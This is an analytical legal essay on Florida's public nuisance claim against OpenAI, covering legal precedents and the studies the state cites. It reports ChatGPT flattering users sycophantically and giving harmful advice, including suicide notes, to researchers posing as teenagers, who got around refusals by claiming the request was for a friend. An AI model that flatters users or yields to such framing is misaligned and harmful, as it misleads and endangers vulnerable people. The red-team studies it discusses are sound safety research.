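Miami-Dade County and its mayor sued 26 gun manufacturers, three trade associations and two dealers to recover the cost of responding to shootings. They also wanted a court to require safety features, such as a design that stops unauthorised people from firing the gun. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology, Inc.* (2001), the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the whole suit.

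The opinion is short, and most of it deals with negligence and product liability. On nuisance, the court held that the county was trying to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary". Florida law reserved gun regulation to the state legislature, so the court would not let the county regulate guns indirectly through a lawsuit. The court added that judges have no power to enact regulations in the form of injunctions. It didn't analyse public rights or control, although the trial judge had ruled that a defendant cannot be liable for a nuisance without controlling the activity that creates it.

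*Penelas* is the most important Florida precedent for OpenAI. Florida trial judges must follow a decision of any district court of appeal unless their own district court or the Florida Supreme Court has ruled differently, so the judge in Highlands County will have to apply *Penelas* or explain why it doesn't fit. It might not fit, for two good reasons. No statute bars the attorney general from dealing with AI the way one barred the county from dealing with guns. And Miami-Dade complained about guns that worked as intended, whereas Florida alleges that ChatGPT is defective and that OpenAI misled people about it. But the passage about injunctions in *Penelas* applies to any plaintiff and any industry.

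Courts in other states have split over public nuisance suits against the gun industry. In *City of Cincinnati v. Beretta U.S.A. Corporation* (2002), the Supreme Court of Ohio held that public nuisance was not limited to harm to land and let the city's claim go ahead. Two years later, the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar suit by Chicago against gun makers, distributors and dealers, along with one by victims' families. The Illinois judges doubted that the public has a right to be free from the threat that someone will misuse a legal product, and their examples of such products included a car and a mobile phone. FindLaw's *A Defeat in Illinois for Suits Asking the Gun Industry* discusses both Illinois suits.

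#### Lead paint

Rhode Island persuaded a jury in 2006 that three former makers of lead pigment had created a public nuisance in the state's homes. The state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict two years later, in State v. Lead Industries Association. The court accepted that lead paint was poisoning children. But it held that a public right concerns resources the public shares and cannot divide, such as air, water and highways, and that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is an individual right. It also held that the companies had lost control of the pigment long before it hurt anyone.

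A California appeal court reached the opposite result in People v. ConAgra (2017). It treated housing as a community resource and held that the companies could be liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, even if they didn't control the paint at the time of the harm. The court upheld liability for houses built before 1951 and told the trial judge to recalculate a $1.15 billion clean-up fund.

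Florida's case resembles *ConAgra* in its emphasis on promotion. But the California court relied on evidence that the companies actually knew of the danger, while Florida alleges in Count X that the defendants "knew, or should have known" that ChatGPT's design would create a nuisance.

#### Opioids

Opioid cases produced the largest sums and some of the clearest defeats. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021. The court declined to apply nuisance law to products because selling a product rarely violates a public right, a maker usually loses control of what it has sold, and liability might never end. Oklahoma's nuisance statute was at least as broad as Florida's, covering acts that endanger the "health, or safety of others", so the broad wording of Florida's statute won't necessarily persuade a court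 there.

The Ohio Supreme Court's 2024 decision is less useful to OpenAI than it looks, because it relied on a statute that has no equivalent in Florida. Two counties had won about $650 million from three pharmacy chains, but the court held that Ohio law no longer allowed nuisance claims based on the sale of a product. Ohio's legislature had brought such claims under its product liability law after the Cincinnati gun case. Florida's statute on dividing fault among several parties, section 768.81, lists nuisance among the theories a plaintiff might use in a product liability action. That suggests Florida's legislators thought a nuisance claim about a product was at least possible, although the statute doesn't create one.

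Plaintiffs have had some success too. In October 2025, a federal appeals court revived a nuisance case that a West Virginia city and county had brought against three opioid distributors.

In its opioid litigation, Florida has already taken a public nuisance claim about a product past the first stage. The state's complaint against drug makers and distributors pleaded public nuisance alongside consumer protection and racketeering claims. A circuit judge in Pasco County refused to dismiss the case in 2019, according to the Florida Attorney General's announcement. Bloomberg Law's *$1.6 Billion in Florida Opioid Deals Imperiled by State Court* (2024) put the resulting settlements at more than $1.6 billion, though a court ruling on separate hospital lawsuits had endangered them. Neither the Pasco County ruling nor the settlements bind the judge in Highlands County, because one trial judge's ruling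 doesn't bind another and a settlement decides no legal question.

In its 2020 *Opinion and Order*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio also refused to dismiss West Boca Medical Center's nuisance claim against makers, distributors and pharmacies. The judge applied Florida law because the hospital is in Palm Beach County.

#### Social media

Cases against social media companies are the closest comparison, because those companies also run online services they can change at any time. Aikey (2026) describes how plaintiffs have presented addictive apps as a public health crisis and compared them to tobacco and opioids.

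The first rulings conflicted. In June 2024, a California state judge threw out school districts' claims seeking payment from the companies for the effects of students' social media use, as reported in The Star's *Social media giants avoid US school districts’ addiction claims* (2024). That October, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, let school districts' claims proceed, according to The Star's *Meta, Google, TikTok must face schools’ addiction claims* (2024).

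Gonzalez Rogers went further in February 2026. The school district of Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky, had sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for negligence and public nuisance, and the companies asked for judgment without a trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in its *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The school district had evidence that students' compulsive use of social media was disrupting its schools. Its superintendent testified that he had spent about a fifth of his working time on social media problems from 2017.

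The judge had already ruled that the claim against the companies could rest on weak age checks, poor parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account, but that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred it from resting on algorithms that promote addictive use. The judge was applying Kentucky law, but if a court takes the same approach to Florida's case, the state's similar complaints about ChatGPT's age checks and parental controls are its safest allegations.

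YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled with the school district before trial (*YouTube, Snap, TikTok settle school district’s social media addiction claims*, The Daily Record, 2026). In August, a federal appeals court rejected the companies' attempt to end more than 3,000 related lawsuits early (*Appeals court allows thousands of lawsuits against social media companies*, The Daily Record, 2026).

That same month, a New Mexico judge found that Meta had caused a public nuisance. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, Lubin (2026), an expert witness in the case, says it was the first such finding against a social media platform. The judge compared the risks from Meta's platforms to "emissions" that reach the surrounding community (quoted in IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site*). The comparison treats a digital service like a factory, the kind of defendant that nuisance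 law has dealt with for centuries.

### Does Count X involve a public right?

The public right element is probably the hardest for Florida. In Count X, the state claims interference with the public's rights to health, safety and peace. The Restatement's first circumstance mentions all three, but its official commentary adds that a public right is collective, unlike each person's right not to be assaulted, defrauded or negligently injured. On that view, pollution is not a public nuisance merely because it deprives a hundred landowners of river water, but it becomes one if it closes a public beach.

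If a chatbot encouraged a thousand teenagers to starve themselves, OpenAI could argue that these were a thousand private injuries, each with its own history and possible lawsuit. Florida could respond that this is a public health problem, and that people who drink from a polluted well also fall ill one at a time. The well is a public matter because those people share the water, so Florida would need to identify what ChatGPT's users share in the same sense. Its best answer may be the model itself, since millions of people talk to the same system and a dangerous tendency in it can reach all of them. But each conversation is private and different, and people who never use ChatGPT haven't lost access to anything.

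The harm to bystanders gives Florida a better argument. The two men killed at Florida State University worked on the campus, and their deaths did not depend on whether they used ChatGPT. Count X expressly covers people affected by the harms as well as users. Safety in a public place is much closer to the traditional idea of a public right than a teenager's private dependence on an app is. The Illinois gun decision is a serious obstacle, because Chicago was also concerned about bystanders and lost. The argument also covers only a small part of the complaint, and does not support the allegations about cognitive decline, addiction or children's data.

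In the school cases, Breathitt County could point to a public service that social media was disrupting. In Count X, Florida says only that the nuisance has imposed "severe economic costs" on the state and its communities. Evidence that schools, emergency rooms or police forces had to divert staff to problems involving ChatGPT would also make the claim more like those that have survived.

### Was the interference unreasonable?

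Count X relies mainly on the conduct alleged in Counts I to IX (paragraph 301), with carelessness and the failure to warn as a separate ground (paragraph 303).

Florida's use of the other nine counts to support Count X fits the Restatement, which treats a breach of a statute as one sign of an unreasonable interference. But it also makes Count X depend on those counts. If a court dismissed the consumer protection counts, for example, Florida could no longer use them to show unlawful conduct. The separate ground for Count X uses much the same ideas as the negligence and failure-to-warn counts, so little of Count X would remain if those failed as well.

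Winning the other counts wouldn't prove a public nuisance either. Florida might show that OpenAI deceived its customers about ChatGPT's reliability, but under the Restatement's commentary, the right not to be defrauded is an individual right, not a public one. A farmer who loses money because ChatGPT gave bad advice about crops may have a consumer claim, but that loss doesn't make ChatGPT a public nuisance. The state has to connect each type of unlawful conduct to health, safety or peace. That is easiest for the alleged failure to test for conversations about suicide and violence, and hardest for the collection of children's data.

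A court would also have to weigh the harm from ChatGPT against its value. Judges traditionally do this in nuisance cases, which is why a noisy railway is not automatically a nuisance. Florida alleges in its design-defect count that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefit, but that is hard to sustain when millions of Floridians choose to use it. The state could more easily argue that it was unreasonable to offer the chatbot to children without age checks. That argument fits its request for a finding about how the defendants market and distribute ChatGPT.

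### Who controls ChatGPT?

Control is Florida's strongest element. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, and its software takes part in every conversation. The company can alter the model, add a filter or close an account, whereas a gun maker or drug company can't change a pistol or pill that a customer has already taken home.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users regardless of truth or safety. Paint companies could not withdraw paint they had already sold in this way. The objection about control that decided the Rhode Island case, and helped decide the Oklahoma one, is therefore much weaker here.

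OpenAI could argue that controlling the chatbot isn't enough, because it didn't control the weapon used in the Florida State University shooting or the person holding it. In separate lawsuits over that shooting, OpenAI has argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The stadium case supports Florida, because an owner can be responsible for conditions at a venue without controlling each visitor. But the drug use in that case took place on the owner's property, while the shooting took place far from anything OpenAI runs.

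Because OpenAI still controls ChatGPT, it can also fix a problem before a court rules. It retired GPT-4o, the model involved in some of the state's most serious allegations, from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost four months before Florida sued. An order to abate a nuisance addresses a present danger, so Florida, which alleges that the danger continues, will need evidence about the models people use now.

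### What must Florida show about causation?

For most of its negligence and product claims, Florida alleges proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm, and foreseeable enough, for the law to impose liability. In Count X, Florida doesn't use that term, but alleges that the defendants "created" a nuisance and that their conduct contributed to it. A court will still require a causal link, but in a nuisance case the plaintiff can link the defendant's conduct to a condition in the community without proving how each person was harmed. Whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths is a separate and harder issue.

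The opioid ruling under Florida law helps the state. The pharmacies argued that people who deliberately misused the drugs were the only legal cause of the harm. The judge disagreed, relying on a 1994 Florida Supreme Court decision that treats misuse as a question of shared fault. He also noted the hospital's claim that many patients became addicted while following their prescriptions. That reasoning would fit allegations that ordinary use of ChatGPT leads to dependence, but it would help the state less where a user was already planning a crime.

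In the Kentucky case, a company's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not the only or even the main one. If a Florida judge took the same view, the state could acknowledge that teenagers' mental health has many causes and still try to show that ChatGPT makes it materially worse. The state would need evidence about the population as well as examples of individual tragedies.

### The overlap with product liability

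Companies have long objected that nuisance claims would displace product liability law. In Tioga v. U.S. Gypsum (1993), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court warned that nuisance could "devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". Legislators and judges developed limits on product liability suits over decades. For example, a plaintiff has to prove a defect or an inadequate warning, and Florida generally bars product suits more than 12 years after delivery. A state might avoid those limits if it could call any widespread injury a nuisance.

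The American Law Institute took a similar position in 2020, when a new Restatement described nuisance as a poor way to deal with dangerous products. The relevant section covers private claims for economic loss, so Florida can argue that it doesn't address a state suing to protect the public. But judges who already doubt product nuisance cases will probably find the section persuasive.

Both sides have a consistency problem. OpenAI has argued in the university shooting suits that ChatGPT isn't a product. If that is right, a nuisance claim about ChatGPT can't displace product law, and OpenAI would have to explain which other body of law should deal with the alleged harm. Florida calls ChatGPT a product in Counts VII and VIII, but its best nuisance argument is that ChatGPT is a service under constant control. Florida doesn't have to choose yet, because the rules allow a plaintiff to plead alternative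 theories.

### Regulating an industry through a lawsuit

OpenAI can also argue that AI safety is a matter for legislators. A court order against OpenAI would not bind Google or Anthropic, and it would be based on the evidence that the two sides chose to present. An OpenAI spokesperson said in October that the company wanted to work with Florida on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company", Hindustan Times reported.

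Florida's September request for a temporary injunction strengthens the objection. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), a sympathetic opinion piece, the motion repeats the claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. Perry reported that Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval". That would amount to a licensing system for a single company, which looks very much like what the court refused to create for guns in *Penelas*. Uthmeier argues that AI companies have themselves asked governments to restrain them, but asking for regulation doesn't mean agreeing that a judge should write it.

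The state's main reply is that the legislature has already acted. In 1832 it banned nuisances that harm public health, in 1917 it authorised civil suits, and it has left both laws in force. It amended section 60.05 in 2020 and section 823.05 in 2021 without adding an exception for technology companies. Applying an old statute to a new danger is an ordinary part of a judge's job, and nuisance law has always covered activities that nobody foresaw when the rules began.

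Florida's legislature has also protected an industry from such suits before, but AI companies have no comparable protection in the state. In March 2001, a month after *Penelas*, legislators were considering a bill to stop the state and local governments from suing gun companies. The Florida Senate's *Senate Staff Analysis and Economic Impact Statement* (2001) explains that the bill covered suits for damages, abatement or an injunction over the lawful design, marketing or sale of guns. At the time, 33 governments around the country had such cases under way. The bill became law, and the Florida Statutes (2024) still require a government that brings a forbidden suit to pay the company's expenses.

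This argument is reasonable but weaker than it seems. The gun companies had already won in court when the legislature protected them, so the 2001 law doesn't show that they would otherwise have been liable. And legislators who left section 823.05 alone in 2021 can't have been deciding anything about ChatGPT, which didn't exist until 2022. Florida's tobacco litigation is a better example for OpenAI to cite, because the legislature passed a law in 1994 that strengthened the state's legal position before the state sued the cigarette companies.

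More recent politics can support either side. Florida's House resisted an AI bill in 2026, so OpenAI could argue that the attorney general is asking a judge for rules legislators were unwilling to pass. Uthmeier has also called for new laws, including criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crime, which might suggest he considers existing laws inadequate. Florida can answer that a bill's failure doesn't repeal an older law. Courts usually give failed bills little weight, because legislators may reject a proposal for many reasons, including that they think current law is sufficient.

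President Trump's December 2025 executive order calls for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI, but an executive order can't cancel a state's nuisance law without authority from Congress.

The strength of the objection depends on what Florida asks a court to do. Judges regularly order companies to stop misleading customers, and an order to add warnings or check ages would be similar. But approving each new AI model would require courts to keep making technical decisions they are badly equipped to make. Florida would have a better chance of getting past *Penelas* if it limited its nuisance claim to the way OpenAI offers ChatGPT in the state.

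## Do the studies Florida cites show harm to the public?

The studies show that ChatGPT has given unreliable answers, and that it has given dangerous ones to researchers posing as troubled teenagers. They are much weaker evidence that it has made people lonelier or less able to think, and none measures how much harm it has done in Florida. Most of the research concerns GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT, or groups ChatGPT with other companies' chatbots.

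A randomised experiment assigns treatments by chance, so the treatment probably caused any clear difference between the groups afterwards. A survey, or a comparison of heavy and light users, shows only that two things occur together. Researchers who type prompts into a chatbot learn what it will produce, but not how it affects people.

### Wrong answers about news, health and law

Florida's main figure on reliability comes from a study that it describes in paragraph 59 as "produced by the BBC and NPR". Florida says that around 45% of questions about world events led chatbots to make errors and misrepresent the news. The BBC led the study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and NPR was only one of the 22 broadcasters that took part.

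In the EBU and BBC study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity without knowing which assistant had written each one. The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 common news questions. The journalists found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of these answers, but citing no source could count as a significant issue, so 45% is not an error rate. The figure was 36% for ChatGPT and 76% for Gemini, which raised the average.

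Florida could have cited a more damaging comparison from the same report. The journalists found significant problems with factual accuracy in about 20% of ChatGPT's answers, the highest share among the four assistants.

The study used ordinary questions that audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?", so it is a better guide to everyday use than most of Florida's evidence. But the broadcasters are in a dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism. They also tested the free version of ChatGPT in May and June 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o. In the BBC's own results for the four assistants, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

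Florida says in paragraph 65 that AI misdiagnoses lay people just as often as they misdiagnose themselves. It cites *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

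Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better at naming conditions and about the same at choosing care. Florida therefore understates one of the study's results, but it also misidentifies where the failure occurred. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Performance fell when participants had to describe the symptoms and interpret the replies. They left out details, and the chatbots sometimes misunderstood them or gave inconsistent advice. Florida accurately quotes the worst example, in which two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

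This is good causal evidence, but it mainly shows a lack of benefit rather than harm, since chatbot users were no more likely than the control group to choose the wrong level of care. The result helps Florida most with its deception count, because the state alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing health. The experiment ran from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would do any better.

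The complaint's clearest example of a burden on a public institution comes from Judge Mark Klingensmith of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal. According to the Florida Attorney General, he has said that his court is seeing more filings that misuse AI. Lawyers who cite invented cases waste the court's time. But Klingensmith was talking about AI in general, and Florida doesn't say how many filings there were or how many hours they took.

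### Loneliness and dependence

In paragraph 72, Florida describes a four-week trial in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. That is almost word for word what the researchers reported. Florida does not mention that this part of the trial shows only a correlation.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. The researchers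 adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The randomised comparisons are less alarming. For the same amount of use, people assigned either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also less dependent. Across the whole trial, loneliness and socialising fell slightly. It is hard to tell whether ChatGPT caused these changes, because every participant used it and the time of year could also explain them.

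Florida uses the trial to support its claims about addicted teenagers, but the participants were adults with an average age of about 40. It also calls the trial an MIT Media Lab study without mentioning that four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The omission is surprising because their employment there would help the state argue that OpenAI knew by March 2025 that heavy use might be linked to dependence.

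A later experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), included the comparison group that this one lacked. Researchers randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companionship app, or to play word games. They found no significant average effect on people's social lives after three weeks. The result doesn't rule out harm to a vulnerable minority, and the experiment didn't test ChatGPT.

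Florida's other evidence on teenage dependence has the same problem. A Drexel University study found signs of addiction in teenagers' Reddit posts, but its title refers to companion chatbots, and posts about overuse can't show how common it is. Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers have used AI for companionship includes anyone who tried it once. A Florida Atlantic University survey comes closer to measuring harm across a population. Among teenagers who used chatbots, 23% said they had felt manipulated or pressured and 13% reported exposure to suicidal messages. Those percentages are less useful to the state because they don't separate ChatGPT from its competitors.

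### Memory and critical thinking

Florida's strongest scientific claim, in paragraph 117, is that in an MIT study of people writing essays with AI, brain activity "was almost halved" and 83% could not remember a passage they had just written. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues released the study in 2025 as a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

The study was small. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions while sensors on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tool, so Florida's 83% represents about 15 people. Only 18 of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

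Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They could not tell whether the MIT team had properly corrected for running so many statistical tests. They also found that two passages in the MIT paper give opposite directions for the same result from the fourth session.

Most important for this case, they point out that Kosmyna's team counted connections between pairs of electrodes that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity, so Florida's "almost halved" is not a fair description.

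A simpler explanation for the memory result than mental decline is that people may struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. Stanković and colleagues also questioned whether reciting a sentence shows learning at all. But the search engine group could quote its essays about as well as the group with no tool. This helps Florida because it suggests that ChatGPT affected recall in a way that ordinary searching did not.

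Florida also says the MIT researchers "discovered" that relying on AI may contribute to "cognitive atrophy". Their term was "cognitive debt", according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on AI use. *PAUSE* traces the idea of chatbot-induced atrophy to a different paper, from 2024.

Better evidence has since come from *PAUSE*, a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. The study can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other chatbots or other changes in those years. But it measures learning in a large population over a long period, which is much closer to what a public nuisance claim needs.

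*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that such a decline could reinforce itself, as students hand over work to AI, lose the skill and then need the tool more. The paper presents this cycle as a possibility, not as something observed from start to finish. It also found that older and more experienced students did not automatically use AI more responsibly.

Florida more clearly overstates a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. The state says the researchers found that excessive AI use weakens judgment and critical thinking. The researchers surveyed office workers and other professionals, who reported how much mental effort they used. In the sentence Florida quotes, the researchers write only that AI "can" reduce critical engagement and could "potentially" cause long-term overreliance.

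### Dangerous advice to teenagers

Some of the most disturbing material in the complaint comes from tests in which researchers posed as teenagers. Florida describes the test that focused on ChatGPT fairly accurately, but its account of another test, which covered ten chatbots, is misleading.

For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Clark posed as three fictional teenagers with mental health problems. He asked each of ten chatbots to endorse six bad ideas and counted 19 endorsements out of a possible 60. In paragraph 77, Florida writes that chatbots "including ChatGPT" supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month 90% of the time, dropping out of school 40% of the time, and dating an older teacher 30% of the time. The 90% figure means that nine of the ten chatbots agreed once each.

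ChatGPT endorsed one of the six ideas, probably the month in the bedroom, since almost every bot supported that. Florida also leaves out the two ideas that the bots handled best. All ten opposed trying cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. A companion app called Nomi did worst, endorsing five ideas. Clark called his work a small pilot study. He chose the bots, wrote the scenarios and pressed each bot for a clear answer.

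The other test is stronger evidence against OpenAI. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts as three 13-year-olds, one interested in self-harm, one in extreme dieting and one in drugs. They used 20 prompts for each, and ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60. As Florida says, it wrote suicide notes for the depressed girl interested in self-harm.

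The group also sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful, or 53%. All the harmful responses came from 36 of the prompts, and the model failed on those consistently, nearly nine times in ten. But the researchers had chosen almost all the prompts to be risky, so the 53% doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. Most of the prompts in this part of the test gave the model no sign that a child was asking.

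Florida says that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed harmful advice. This closely follows an Associated Press (AP) account in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. AP journalists had reviewed more than three hours of the researchers' exchanges with ChatGPT. Florida does not mention that ChatGPT sometimes refused, or that the researchers got around refusals by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation. A real teenager could do the same, which makes the omission less important.

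This part of the complaint also quotes a chatbot that may not have been ChatGPT. A researcher posing as a girl who heard voices proposed a trip into the woods, and the chatbot replied that it sounded like "a fun adventure". Florida takes this from a Stanford article about AI companions and doesn't identify the chatbot. Florida then concludes in paragraph 83 that "every investigation" into teenagers' use of ChatGPT has reached the same result. Clark's test, in which ChatGPT rejected five of six bad ideas, doesn't fit that claim.

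### The design features Florida blames

Florida argues that these results follow from deliberate choices. It blames four features of ChatGPT: sycophancy, a memory that is on by default, suggestions that keep a conversation going, and human-like speech. The state says OpenAI wanted longer conversations because they produce training data and sell subscriptions.

Florida's claim that ChatGPT is sycophantic has the most support. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The ratio alone proves little, because "yes" is often the right answer. The Post also used conversations that users had made public, which are not a random sample. Florida quotes three conspiracy theories from the same collection, including one about the Holocaust, without saying how common such answers were.

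Experiments offer better evidence. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI. Those effects could reach people who never use a chatbot, such as someone in a quarrel with a user.

OpenAI's own statements may be more useful to the state than any of this research. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in April 2025, the company acknowledged that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users and had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. In August 2025 it said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, and that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. These admissions support an allegation of carelessness better than one of deliberate manipulation, because training a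 model on what users like can produce flattery that nobody planned.

Florida's best example of a financial motive is Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI. He spent weeks discussing a worthless mathematical theory with ChatGPT. Florida says ChatGPT told him the theory was real and that he needed a paid subscription to develop it, and that he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Both figures come from one conversation that went badly wrong.

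There is less evidence on memory, a feature OpenAI introduced in 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate thought that stored context made ChatGPT's safeguards easier to get around, but did not test this by switching memory off. Altman himself has connected memory to reliance, saying that some young people don't make life decisions without asking ChatGPT and that memory had been "a real change there". In July 2025 he called the problem "emotional overreliance" and said OpenAI was trying to work out what to do.

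In the same group's test, 297 of the 638 harmful responses included suggestions to continue. Some offered more of the dangerous material, such as help with a fictional suicide note. Such suggestions might help someone revising for an exam, so the objection is to their use in dangerous conversations.

The loneliness trial provides little support for Florida's complaint about human-like speech. People who used the more expressive voice were less dependent on ChatGPT than those who used text, and with heavy use the neutral voice had the worse results. But every version in the trial talked like a person, so the researchers did not test Florida's more specific complaint that ChatGPT calls itself "I" and imitates emotion.

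### Age checks and parental controls

Florida says in paragraph 73 that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check "whatsoever". That isn't quite right for people with accounts, because ChatGPT asked for a date of birth when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested sign-up in 2025. But it let a user who claimed to be 13 start immediately, without evidence of the parental permission that OpenAI's terms required.

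OpenAI added parental controls that September. Parents who link their account to a child's can set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive a warning if the system detects acute distress. Florida objects to the limits on linking and alerts, and also complains that parents can't request the information their child has given ChatGPT.

In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages, which Florida doesn't mention when it describes the missing safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026) explains that the system considers how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and any age the owner has given. If the account seems to belong to someone under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. It also defaults to the safer settings when the user's age is unclear.

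Age prediction weakens the claim that OpenAI did nothing, but it only estimates users' ages and doesn't verify them. Its value depends on how many children it misses, and it has little history to use for new users. It also doesn't obviously identify children under 13, whose data is the subject of the COPPA count, because it is designed to detect users under 18.

OpenAI went further on August 18, eleven weeks after Florida sued, when it announced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* that it automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The version avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT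 for Teens* that the experts thought OpenAI still had to prove it could be trusted.

OpenAI could cite the teen version to argue that a court order is unnecessary, but that version also suggests that a less human-like chatbot was possible all along. Florida's evidence code generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence or a product defect. The state could still use them to show that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI disputed that.

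### Tests of newer models

None of the tests described above used GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model when Florida sued in June 2026. Their results can still support penalties for what OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025.

The first independent results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were poor. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 120 risky prompts each to GPT-5 and GPT-4o and found harmful content in 63 of GPT-5's responses and 52 of GPT-4o's, according to Futurism. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reported that GPT-5 also encouraged users to continue 99% of the time. With only 120 prompts, the difference in harmful responses could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence of improvement.

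The original GPT-5 also scored poorly in OpenAI's own tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August version with an October 2025 update. Scores go up to 1, and higher scores mean safer answers.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
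| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when OpenAI launched GPT-5, and the company ran them on the August version later. This gives Florida a good argument that OpenAI's testing was inadequate, separate from its allegation that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o. The October scores suggest a large improvement, although OpenAI designed both the tests and the model.

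OpenAI also says it consulted more than 170 mental health professionals and reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. In a test described in the same article, GPT-5 failed to challenge a character who talked about "purifying" himself and his wife with fire, and suggested emergency help only after the scenario became more extreme.

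The most recent test of ChatGPT with supposed teenagers was in early 2026, when CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as two 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots about school shootings, bombings and other attacks. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, and ChatGPT was among them, according to the headline of *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026). The test is better evidence of a continuing danger than anything involving GPT-4o, but it predates GPT-5.5 and the teen version.

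### The benefits

Florida has to consider ChatGPT's benefits as well as its harms. To show that OpenAI's practices are unfair, the state alleges that they cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit. The design-defect count involves a similar comparison. Florida repeatedly says in the complaint that the harms are greater, but it doesn't try to measure the benefits in the passages about the studies.

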